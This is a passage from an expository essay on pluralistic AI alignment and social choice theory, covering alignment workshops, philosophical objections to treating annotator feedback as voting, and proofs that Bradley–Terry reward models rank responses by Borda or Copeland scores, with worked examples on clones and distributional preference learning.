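Kasirzadeh's demand is also hard to satisfy fully. If legitimate authority must settle the first-order choices, someone must first decide who has that authority, and people can dispute that decision too. Kasirzadeh offers no single correct procedure, and argues that treating any version of pluralism as universally right would contradict pluralism. Her more modest practical proposal is that developers publish "value cards" recording their choices at both levels. This is close to Mishra's advice to disclose the voting rule, but covers more of the decisions made before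 the vote.

### Vancouver and Seoul

The first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop took place on 14 December 2024 at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in Vancouver, two months after the voting theorists met in Santiago. Its nine organisers included Mitchell Gordon, an author of the *Roadmap*. The keynote speakers included Melanie Mitchell, Michael Bernstein and Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. According to *NeurIPS Keynote* (Stone, 2025), Lazar spoke about the philosophical foundations of pluralistic alignment.

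The NeurIPS page for the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop lists 42 papers by two or more authors. It omits single-author papers, such as Kasirzadeh's and Qiu's, so the workshop accepted at least 44. At least three were about combining preferences as social choice theorists do: Qiu's, which the organisers chose as a contributed talk, and those by Kadekodi and colleagues and by Alamdari and colleagues.

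The true number is probably higher. Aviv Ovadya, Smitha Milli, Kasirzadeh and five others wrote one of the papers. Joel Miller and Christopher Kanich wrote another with Glen Weyl, an economist known for his work on voting mechanisms. Even so, social choice was a minority interest at the workshop.

The second workshop was scheduled for 11 July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. Four of the original organisers returned, joined by Taylor Sorensen and Liwei Jiang, two more *Roadmap* authors. The workshop's programme, *Pluralistic Alignment @ ICML 2026 Workshop*, lists Kasirzadeh, Gordon, Alice Oh of KAIST and Xiaoyuan Yi of Microsoft Research Asia as speakers. The planned panel included employees of Google and Google DeepMind, so developers were to have some part in the discussion.

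The organisers invited papers from philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, the social sciences and policy studies, and case studies of applications. They listed "different forms of aggregation" under the social sciences and democratic processes under policy. The machine learning topics included training methods and handling disagreement between annotators. In the official abstract for ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, the organisers said they would draw on "established governance mechanisms and consensus-building practices". Neither the call for papers nor the abstract mentions voting or social choice theory by name.

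The two communities overlap through a few people. Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote *Policy Aggregation*, later attended the Bellairs workshop on social choice and learning. Milli, who co-wrote two of the Vancouver papers, worked with the social choice theorist Sonja Kraiczy on choosing representatives from a simulated population. But neither Conitzer nor any of his 11 co-authors on the position paper co-wrote any of the 42 listed papers, and nobody who ran the social choice workshops helped to organise either pluralistic alignment workshop.

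They also test their ideas differently. A voting theorist usually asks which axioms a rule satisfies for every possible set of preferences, and a proof can reveal failures that no test included. The *Roadmap* and the methods that followed it measure particular models against surveys, perspectives or juries, which can reveal failures caused by training rather than by the rule. *Policy Aggregation* reached both audiences, since NeurIPS also accepted it for its main conference.

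## Objections to treating alignment as voting

Voting theorists and pluralists disagree about how many answers a model should give, but both want developers to consider people's conflicting views. Other critics doubt that voting is a good way to think about alignment. They question whether annotators' choices express preferences, whether preferences should count for so much, and whether any formula can give a company's hired annotators the authority of an electorate.

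### Preferences and standards

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the idea that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences. The usual technical argument for it is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that a utility function describes each person's choices between uncertain outcomes, that another describes the AI system's choices, and that the system prefers any outcome that everyone prefers. If people also share the same beliefs, the system's utility for an outcome x must be a weighted sum,

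U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individual utilities and the weights stay the same for every outcome. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, because someone who did not know which person they would be should consider each possibility equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that a utility function can represent each person's preferences. People sometimes cannot rank two options, which is different from finding them equally good. Someone torn between a frank answer and a comforting one may remain torn after a typo in the comforting one is fixed. If the two answers had been equally good to them, the correction would have settled the choice. A utility function gives every option a number, so it cannot represent this state, and an annotator who has to pick a winner cannot report it. People's preferences also change over time, and it is often unclear whether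 a system should serve their present preferences or their later ones.

The most important point Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make about RLHF is that annotators may not want the responses they choose for themselves. Annotators usually judge which response better meets a standard, such as being less harmful or following the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If most say yes, a developer has learned what people would enjoy, but not whether the model should write the stories.

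In that case, they suggest copyright holders might have a veto, whatever the majority wants. For harmful language, a developer might choose annotators from the groups most directly affected, who may also know more about the harm. More generally, they want AI systems to follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected have negotiated. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant would respect its user's autonomy, allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, and refuse to harm others.

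Much of this is compatible with social choice theory, which also covers judgments. In judgment aggregation, people accept or reject logically connected propositions, and a rule combines their verdicts. In the earlier example of the safe and helpful response, the model gives the response if the developer derives the conclusion from separate majority votes on safety and helpfulness, but withholds it if people vote only on the conclusion.

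Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this difficulty is general. No procedure can treat all people alike and all propositions alike and still return complete, consistent judgments in every such case. So a developer who replaces preferences with standards must still choose an aggregation rule, because people can share a standard and disagree about whether a response meets it.

Negotiating the standards also requires a way to reach a decision. Suppose each stakeholder has an independent 10% chance of rejecting a proposed norm. Ten stakeholders would all accept it about 35% of the time, and a hundred almost never would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers could use norms that people would hypothetically accept, and that people who disagree can often use separate systems. These answers help less when one system affects everybody and people disagree about what a reasonable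 person would accept. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves expect a full theory of alignment by agreement to draw on social choice, game theory and bargaining theory.

The complaints about forced choices and unstated standards apply mainly to pairwise comparisons, and a developer can partly address them by letting annotators answer "neither" or judge each standard separately. The case for vetoes applies to any rule that gives everyone's preferences equal weight, but Conitzer and colleagues do not insist on such a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a single AI planner for all of humanity would be impossible to run efficiently, and that no developer has an incentive to build one. This is a good argument against such a planner, but training a chatbot on a jury's rankings is a much less ambitious project.

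### What people are owed

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and Geoff Keeling of Google describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. Two common accounts of the goal are that a model should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both give too little guidance for systems that work in many settings and affect several parties. If a landlord asks a model to draft an eviction notice, for example, the landlord's intention is clear but does not settle what the model owes the tenant. They also think both accounts neglect the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects.

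One possible objection to voting would remain even with better ballots. The strength of a person's preference can differ from the strength of their claim, which is what others owe them. A thousand people might enjoy a model's jokes about a private individual's illness while that individual objects. Even if a developer could measure everyone's feelings exactly, and the total enjoyment outweighed the distress, the individual could reply that nobody was entitled to that enjoyment.

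However, Gabriel and Keeling's own proposal leaves plenty of work for social choice theorists. They argue that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. One of the main questions in social choice theory is what makes a collective procedure fair, and axioms such as anonymity and non-dictatorship partly answer it. Gabriel had argued in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), that theorists should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than for the true moral principles. Halpern and colleagues cite that paper when they describe the aim of alignment in almost the same way.

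Treating voters equally may be unfair when their claims differ in strength. The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, starts from Gabriel's 2020 paper and applies the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. According to its title, the talk recommends adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. For example, if two people want incompatible behaviour from a model and one has a claim twice as strong as the other's, a weighted lottery would favour that person two times in three. Always following the stronger claim would give the weaker one no effect.

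Social choice theorists can design a lottery, or a voting rule with weights and vetoes, but they cannot tell from the ballots how strong each person's claim is. Developers need a moral or legal argument to determine that. This limits what voting theory can do for alignment, whether annotators compare two responses, rate them or vote on a constitution.

### Annotators as expert judges

One could see annotators as examiners rather than voters. When two examiners give the same essay different marks, the school checks the marking scheme. Similarly, the developer writes guidelines, the annotators apply them, and a disagreement means that somebody has made a mistake. If this view is right, engineers are correct to treat disagreement as noise.

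Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much a set of principles leaves to the annotator. They compare annotators with judges, who also have to apply general principles to particular cases. For any two responses there are three possibilities:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
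- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Annotators can understand the principles perfectly and still disagree about which response is better, and only a consensus settles the choice. In an example from the paper, a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate asks a model why. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer a response that lists possible illnesses, one who puts referral to experts first may prefer "see a doctor", and one who wants to reduce anxiety may prefer reassurance.

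To measure how often this happens, Buyl and colleagues took the 21 seed principles, or starting examples, from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that collected principles from the public. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured in two public datasets of human comparisons, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of an Anthropic dataset. The principles conflicted in roughly 15–20% of the pairs. Where the principles agreed, annotators still chose the other response 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in the PKU data, choices that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary.

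The figures are hard to interpret, though they seem to support the view that much disagreement is error. Neither dataset came with these 21 principles, so an annotator who went against them may have been following other principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the 21. Anthropic "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful and harmless, so its annotators had few detailed instructions to misapply, and the comparison with examiners fits them badly.

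Buyl and colleagues also measured which principles annotators favor when principles conflict. If an annotator sides with "avoid harm" over "be helpful" in 70 of 100 conflicts, the first principle has a supremacy of 0.7 over the second. The researchers then gave each principle a weight by fitting the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula, with principles in place of responses. With only these two principles, the gap between their weights would be ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Reward models trained on human comparisons could reproduce the annotators' priorities closely, but the priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly.

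Discretion is therefore spread over several stages. The developer selects the principles and the annotators, the annotators decide which principle takes priority in a given case, and the trained models may rank the principles differently again. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, adds that many of these choices appear only in the responses a model produces in use, so an audit of a fixed dataset can miss them. Unlike judges, annotators who only pick the better response give no reasons, and no system of precedent and appeal corrects them.

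Voting theory can help even if annotators are experts, because a group of experts can be more accurate than one. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) sets out the limits of this epistemic argument. The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that each member is right more often than not and that their errors are independent.

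Shared guidelines can break the second condition. Suppose an ambiguous instruction misleads every annotator in 20% of cases, and each annotator is right 87.5% of the time in the other 80%, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If their errors were independent, the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right. Here the majority is wrong whenever the instruction misleads everyone, so it can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many annotators the developer hires.

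Steingrüber and Baum point out that the jury theorem could also be applied to a panel of experts alone, so it does not favour letting the public decide. The theorem also assumes there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty about moral truth that leads many people to favour democratic methods. The epistemic argument is therefore strongest for factual questions, such as whether a medical answer is accurate, and weak for deciding how to weigh accuracy against reassurance.

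A developer could test how much of its annotators' disagreement is error by clarifying the guidelines and asking them again. Mistakes should become rarer, while differences over priorities should mostly remain. Pairwise comparisons make the two hard to tell apart because they record no reasons. Richer feedback would help, but somebody would still have to decide which principle takes priority. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat a constitution as a product of aggregation that still leaves conflicts to resolve.

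### Hired annotators and public authority

An election result has authority partly because citizens have a right to take part, live under the result, and can remove the government at the next election. Changing how annotators' preferences are combined, for example by replacing the Borda count with ranked pairs, does not put annotators in the same position. They take part because a company hired them, and they may never use the product. The company can also select people who agree with its researchers, as OpenAI partly did.

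Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov make a related argument in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, a notice from their research group, MINT, they examined crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and Constitutional AI. They concluded that where reasonable people disagree about morality, none of these methods makes a model's controversial outputs politically legitimate enough, or gives us good enough reason to think them correct.

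Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses the problem of choosing norms with the problem of putting them into a system. RLHF and Constitutional AI are techniques for the second problem, and they are compatible with any way of choosing the norms. Philosophers could write a constitution, or everyone affected could vote on one. A developer could take the judgments for RLHF from experts or from the public.

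The distinction is useful, but it holds only if someone resolves the disagreements before training begins. When annotators' judgments conflict, fitting the reward model settles which ones prevail, so in practice the technique also determines the norms. Schuster and Kilov's objection then applies to the developer who left that decision to training.

Steingrüber and Baum also examine what public participation is supposed to achieve. If everyone knew which norms were correct, a developer could justify a model by showing that it followed them. Since nobody can show this, advocates of democratic methods hope to fill the gap by giving everyone affected a say. The most promising argument, according to Steingrüber and Baum, is that this would prevent illegitimate coercion. It depends on four claims:

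- A model's alignment can really coerce its users.
- This coercion would be illegitimate without further justification.
- A democratic procedure can supply that justification.
- Leaving the choice to experts cannot prevent the illegitimate coercion.

It is uncertain whether alignment can coerce users. A user who dislikes one chatbot's values can often switch to another, though this becomes harder if one company dominates the market. A job applicant screened by an AI system has no such choice. The argument for public control is therefore stronger for systems that make decisions about people than for systems they choose to consult.

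Social choice theorists can reply that deciding who votes is already part of their programme. Conitzer and colleagues discuss representative samples, elected representatives and delegation. A legitimate electorate would also need an aggregation rule. The 23 voters in the earlier example could all be citizens entitled to decide, and their ballots would still produce three different winners depending on the rule. Steingrüber and Baum note that a procedure can involve everyone without being democratic, as a knockout bowling tournament would. So the choice of rule affects legitimacy but cannot create it alone.

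Rankings, ratings and written comments all come from people whom somebody selected, so this objection applies to the whole programme. Kasirzadeh's question about who has the authority to make such choices also applies to this selection, and a company that consults the public can still decide what to do with the answers. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining public and expert input. For example, the people affected could list the reasons that matter in a situation, and experts could add missing reasons or veto some. This procedure would need its own rule for when the two groups disagree.

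### Whether aggregation can wait

The distinction between choosing norms and implementing them also suggests that finding the fairest goal may be premature if developers cannot make a model reliably follow any goal. A model whose training fails in a dangerous situation is as likely to violate a democratically chosen objective as one written by a single engineer.

An experiment by Buyl and colleagues gives this objection some support. They used their reward models to train two small language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B, by RLHF. On Anthropic's data, the reward model based on Llama went against a consensus of principles 21.8% of the time. The Llama language model did so 66.1% of the time before RLHF and 67.3% afterwards. Across both language models and both datasets, RLHF changed this figure by at most about two percentage points. Buyl and colleagues conclude that RLHF may not be enough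 to pass the annotators' priorities on to a language model. However, they tested the language models by asking which of two responses was better, and a model might learn to write better responses without getting better at judging them.

One reply is that developers cannot fully separate the technical and normative sides of alignment, which Gabriel argued in 2020 are interrelated. The training method limits which values a system can represent, since a single reward function cannot represent a majority cycle or two options that a person is unable to rank. If engineers perfect such a method before they ask about values, they will already have excluded some possible answers.

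Safety work also raises collective questions. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but people disagree about what failure rate is acceptable, so Brill's team set out to combine judgments about risk. Aggregation would be no less important with a perfectly reliable model, because the model would carry out whatever goal its developer chose, and anyone who disagreed with that goal could no longer hope that the training would fail.

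The objection from priority is about which research should come first, not whether any claim about voting is true, and it applies to every form of feedback. It is strongest against work that improves the aggregation rule inside a reward model without checking what the trained language model does. Halpern and colleagues judge a reward model by the policy it produces, so they already accept that work in their own field should be checked this way.

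## Whether reward learning is already a voting rule

If fitting a reward model to conflicting judgments is already a kind of vote, developers cannot leave voting out of RLHF, though several of these objections assume they can.

Engineers usually treat fitting a reward model as statistical estimation, with disagreement as noise around one true quality. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the field from this perspective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though they acknowledge that feedback is subjective and often varies between people. Voting theorists see the same calculation as a vote count that isn't acknowledged as one. For an idealised reward model, a theorem shows exactly how the votes are combined.

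### The Borda theorem

Suppose engineers have a fixed set of responses to one prompt and know, for every pair, what share of annotators prefers each response. If they weight all pairs equally and let the reward model give each response whatever score fits best, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score. A response's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

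The proof is short. Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model means minimising the sum, over all pairs, of

−P(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y)).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For the reward of y, this gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z), summed over all rivals z.

The left side is the total support the model predicts for y against the other responses, and the right side is the support y actually has, which equals n − 1 times its Borda score. The model can therefore mispredict individual comparisons and still match each response's average support exactly.

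Adding ½, the value of σ when y is compared with itself, to both sides turns the left side into f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses z. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

If all annotators prefer one response to every other, the loss keeps falling as that response's reward rises, so there is no minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees a unique solution and leaves the theorem intact. A more serious problem is the theorem's assumption that the model can score each response freely, which real reward models cannot do. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* calls the Borda count "arguably impractical for RLHF".

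Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the proof to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results, with players in place of responses. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the chances of winning actually followed the Bradley–Terry model, so that each player had one true strength. In 2009 Lowell Anderson and colleagues compared Zermelo's method with Borda voting and stated the theorem in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF in December 2023. The equation is older than Arrow's theorem, and engineers who chose the Bradley–Terry model for chatbots were also choosing a voting rule.

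### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. This is the five-voter colour example from *Jackpot!* with more voters. X is the Condorcet winner, since 60% prefer it to each of the others.

| Response | Support against each rival | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% against Y, 60% against Z | 0.6 | 0 |
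| Y | 40% against X, 100% against Z | 0.7 | 0.305 |
| Z | 40% against X, 0% against Y | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The table sets X's reward to zero. Y gets the highest reward even though 60% of annotators prefer X to Y. The model predicts that 58% prefer Y to X, when only 40% do, and that 82% prefer Y to Z, when everyone does. The two errors cancel out in Y's total.

Suppose the base model produces the three responses equally often. After training on these rewards with a penalty strength λ of 1, the model gives Y 51% of the time, X 38% and Z 11%. With λ = 0.1, it gives Y about 95% of the time and X less than 5%.

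There is a case for choosing Y, since no one ranks it last and 40 people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours a broadly acceptable response over one backed by a narrow majority. Critics of the rule have long complained that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the loss function, not only because of safety training. This is a prediction from the theorem, and testing it would require separating the two causes.

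The influence of Z, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. In Halpern and colleagues' more general version of the theorem, the Borda score is an average over the responses engineers sample for comparison, weighted by how often each comes up. If X and Y come up equally often, Y wins when Z makes up more than a fifth of the sample and X wins when Z makes up less, even if nobody's opinion changes.

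Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. Here X would win if more than 20 of its 60 supporters pretended to like Y least.

### When disagreement really is noise

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is not in the reward model's input. This includes who the annotator is, which standard they were applying, and any random mistakes they make, all of which the theorem covers.

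They also prove a result that supports the statistical view. Suppose hidden context adds an independent random error to the value of each response, and the errors all follow the same distribution. Under a mild further condition, ranking by Borda score is then the same as ranking by average utility. Majority preferences also agree with this ranking if the errors take the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that majority preferences then contain no cycles and that the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner. When disagreement is noise of this kind, it makes no practical difference whether engineers treat reward learning as statistical estimation or as a voting rule.

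The difference matters when people disagree more about some responses than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps mostly high-income students apply to college. Most of them do not want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, although the few who need the information would gain far more from it than the others would lose. Casper and colleagues had raised the same problem, that comparisons do not record how strongly people feel.

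Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's individual rankings, so someone who desperately needs a response can do no more than rank it first. This also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which the researchers think could be dangerous to cater to.

A reward model can disagree with both majority voting and average utility even when those two agree. In one of their examples, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option b is valued at 3 by 90% of people and at 1 by the other 10%, all of whom value a at 0. Everyone values option c at 2. Option a has the highest average value, 6, and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. But b beats c by 90% to 10%, which gives b a Borda score of 0.65 against 0.6 for a, so b gets the highest reward.

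Developers can partly test whether disagreement is the kind of noise that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because odds multiply in that model. If two-thirds of annotators prefer one response to a second, and two-thirds prefer the second to a third, the odds are 2 to 1 each time. The odds that an annotator prefers the first to the third must then be 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The X, Y, Z data fail this test badly. Since 60% prefer X to Y and everybody prefers Y to Z, the model implies that everybody should prefer X to Z, but only 60% do.

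*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* develops this idea into a measure called agreement cost, the part of a reward model's error that comes from forcing inconsistent comparisons onto one scale. In experiments on three real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, agreement cost grew as the models distinguished responses more finely. Data can pass the odds test even when disagreement isn't noise, because with only two responses any split fits the model perfectly.

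### Scoring disagreement as well as quality

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the scores of response y follow a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y). The chance that y beats z is then

Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the better response wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed scores. In both versions the spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as engineers collect more data.

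This model can match the X, Y, Z data almost exactly by giving X the highest mean and a very wide spread, and giving Y and Z narrow spreads. A cautious developer could rank the responses by a low percentile of their scores instead of by their mean, which would put Y first. The developer still has to choose between X and Y, but can now see that X is divisive.

To test the method, the researchers used an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts often revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned reward models from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

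They tested these models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each model ranked the harmful response higher, and how often its rankings matched human annotators' judgments of which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
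|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

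In the best case, ranking by the 1st percentile cut harmful choices from 47 of the 187 pairs to 25 and lowered accuracy by two percentage points. The improvement came from this cautious ranking. When the researchers ranked by the mean, both new models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did.

The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's distribution. For the version with normal distributions, this share was 89% on the helpfulness data, 77% on the harmlessness data and 53% on the combined data.

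The experiment shows that conflicting standards can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but the researchers had deliberately increased the conflict. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when both applied the same standard, so the relabelling also added errors. The researchers tested only reward models and did not train a chatbot on them. A 1st-percentile ranking might be less attractive when the disagreement is between people, because a very small group could block any response it strongly disliked.

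Later researchers have tried to preserve more of the disagreement. A spread of scores for one response shows that people disagree about it, but not whether the people who dislike it also dislike another response. A 2025 method by Halpern and colleagues fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices reproduce the observed share of people who prefer each response, so each function can represent a consistent point of view.

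### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The Borda theorem assumes that engineers fit the reward model to the actual shares. If they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, as many projects do, every share becomes 0% or 100%. A response's average support then depends only on how many contests it wins, which is how Copeland's rule ranks responses.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove that the fitted rewards follow this ranking. In the example, X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, so X now gets the highest reward, though the annotators, their opinions and the Bradley–Terry formula have not changed. Xiao and colleagues also show that if every annotator has ranked all the responses, this method always follows unanimous preferences and puts a Condorcet winner first.

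Siththaranjan and colleagues had already noted that pairwise shares are enough to calculate both the Borda and the Copeland ranking. A developer who records the shares can therefore switch between the two rules without asking annotators anything new. Plurality voting, by contrast, requires everyone's first choice. Among rules that award points by rank, the Borda count is the only one that depends on pairwise shares alone.

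Copeland's rule also has drawbacks. It ignores the size of each majority and needs many annotators per pair. If a developer draws three of the 100 annotators at random, a majority of them prefers X to Y only 65% of the time. With eleven annotators, this rises to 75%. Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of their proposal is that it needs significantly more annotators and data.

### One annotator per comparison

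Xiao and colleagues also try to explain why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many axioms. They argue that the violations do not arise with the data developers usually collect. They assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different annotators may judge different pairs. The share of annotators who prefer one response to the other is then always 0% or 100%, and ordinary RLHF gives the same ranking as Copeland's rule.

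Under this assumption, they prove that RLHF ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, and reproduces the full majority ranking if the majorities are consistent. A Condorcet winner wins all its contests, so it has more wins than any other response. Its reward would rise without limit, so in practice the fit needs a penalty like the one Siththaranjan and colleagues use.

Each of these majorities, however, is a single person. Suppose a developer draws a separate annotator at random for each of the three pairs in the example:

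- Y wins both its contests 40% of the time and gets the highest reward.
- X wins both its contests 36% of the time and gets the highest reward.
- The results form a cycle 24% of the time, and all three rewards are equal.

The reward model satisfies Xiao and colleagues' conditions every time, yet Y comes first more often than X, even though 60% of the population prefers X to either alternative. If one annotator judges all three pairs, as when OpenAI's annotators ranked the responses to a prompt, X comes first 60% of the time and Y 40%.

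The two theorems are compatible. Both follow from the same equation, which Siththaranjan and colleagues apply to the preferences of a population and Xiao and colleagues apply to single recorded judgments. The Borda result is more relevant to deciding whether a model reflects what most people want.

It may also describe real training better. Xiao and colleagues analyse each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of prompts and treats similar ones alike. Suppose many similar prompts each have responses like X, Y and Z, and a different annotator judges each pair. Y wins 1.4 contests per prompt on average, X wins 1.2 and Z wins 0.4. These averages are twice the Borda scores, so a model that cannot distinguish the prompts will rank Y first.

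Xiao and colleagues call RLHF's agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it depends on developers saving money by using one annotator per comparison. They do not present their result as a defence of current practice. Even with one annotator per comparison, RLHF can violate unanimity. If the only annotator's choices among three responses form a cycle, all three get the same reward, even though that annotator preferred the first to the second. The paper also does not test whether RLHF succeeds because it satisfies these conditions. RLHF may instead work well because annotators largely agree on many tasks.

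Xiao and colleagues also question whether a ranking is the right goal for a language model, which gives different responses with different probabilities. Their strictest condition requires each group of like-minded annotators to influence the output in proportion to its size. In the example, the model would give X 60% of the time, Y 40% and Z never, as if it followed one annotator drawn at random. The fitted rewards instead give X 38%, Y 51% and Z 11% when λ = 1. To meet the condition, they suggest reweighting the loss function using the share of annotators who rank each response first. Developers would have to ask annotators for their first choices, because these cannot be worked out from pairwise shares.

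## Whether the known failures of voting rules appear in reward models

If a reward model follows a known voting rule, it may share that rule's known faults. Theorists have looked in particular at whether near-duplicate responses can change the outcome, whether the model can go against a preference that everyone shares, and whether annotators can gain by misreporting their views. A proof can establish that a fault occurs for some set of responses and annotators, but measuring how often it occurs requires experiments on trained language models.

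### Near-duplicate responses

Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one, which 48% prefer. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26% of the first choices, and the Indian restaurant wins under plurality voting with 48%. Instant runoff avoids this by eliminating one floor and transferring its votes to the other, so the Chinese restaurant wins by 52% to 48%.

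The two floors are clones, near-duplicates that people rank almost identically against everything else. A voting rule is independent of clones, a property Nicolaus Tideman defined in 1987, if adding a clone never changes whether an option that isn't one of the clones wins, though it may change which clone wins. Conitzer and colleagues expect clones to be common among chatbot responses because a language model often gives the same answer in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions of an answer in a sample may reflect how engineers collected the responses as much as what people prefer.

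The Borda count, which an idealised reward model follows, lacks independence of clones. Under plurality voting, a clone takes votes from the original, but under the Borda count a slightly worse clone can help the original. In the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, all 100 annotators rank Y directly above Z, as they might if Z were Y with a typing error. Without Z, X beats Y by 60 votes to 40. Adding Z to the sample gives Y a comparison that it wins 100 to 0, and the reward model then ranks Y first.

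In that example every annotator notices the error. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, assume instead that annotators choose almost at random between nearly identical responses. If there are only two distinct responses, copying one of them then cannot change the winner. With three it can. In their example, copying c moves the win from a to b:

| Response | Support against a | Support against b | Support against c | Average support | Average after copying c |
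|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 64% | 45% | 54% | 51% |
| b | 36% | – | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| c | 55% | 36% | – | 46% | 47% |

Response b does well against c, and a does badly. A second copy of c makes both results count twice. Engineers could find and merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Procaccia and colleagues therefore change the loss function so that responses in a crowded area count for less. They represent each response by an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. They divide the space of possible responses into regions, each containing the points closest to one sampled response. A response's weight is its region's share of the space. The new loss multiplies the term for each comparison of y and z by w(y) · w(z), the product of their weights.

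Suppose the space is a unit square with three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to about 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy share the remaining 0.42, only slightly more than the third's original 0.375. In the table's example, if a, b and c start with equal weights, the copy of c takes half of c's weight and a stays first.

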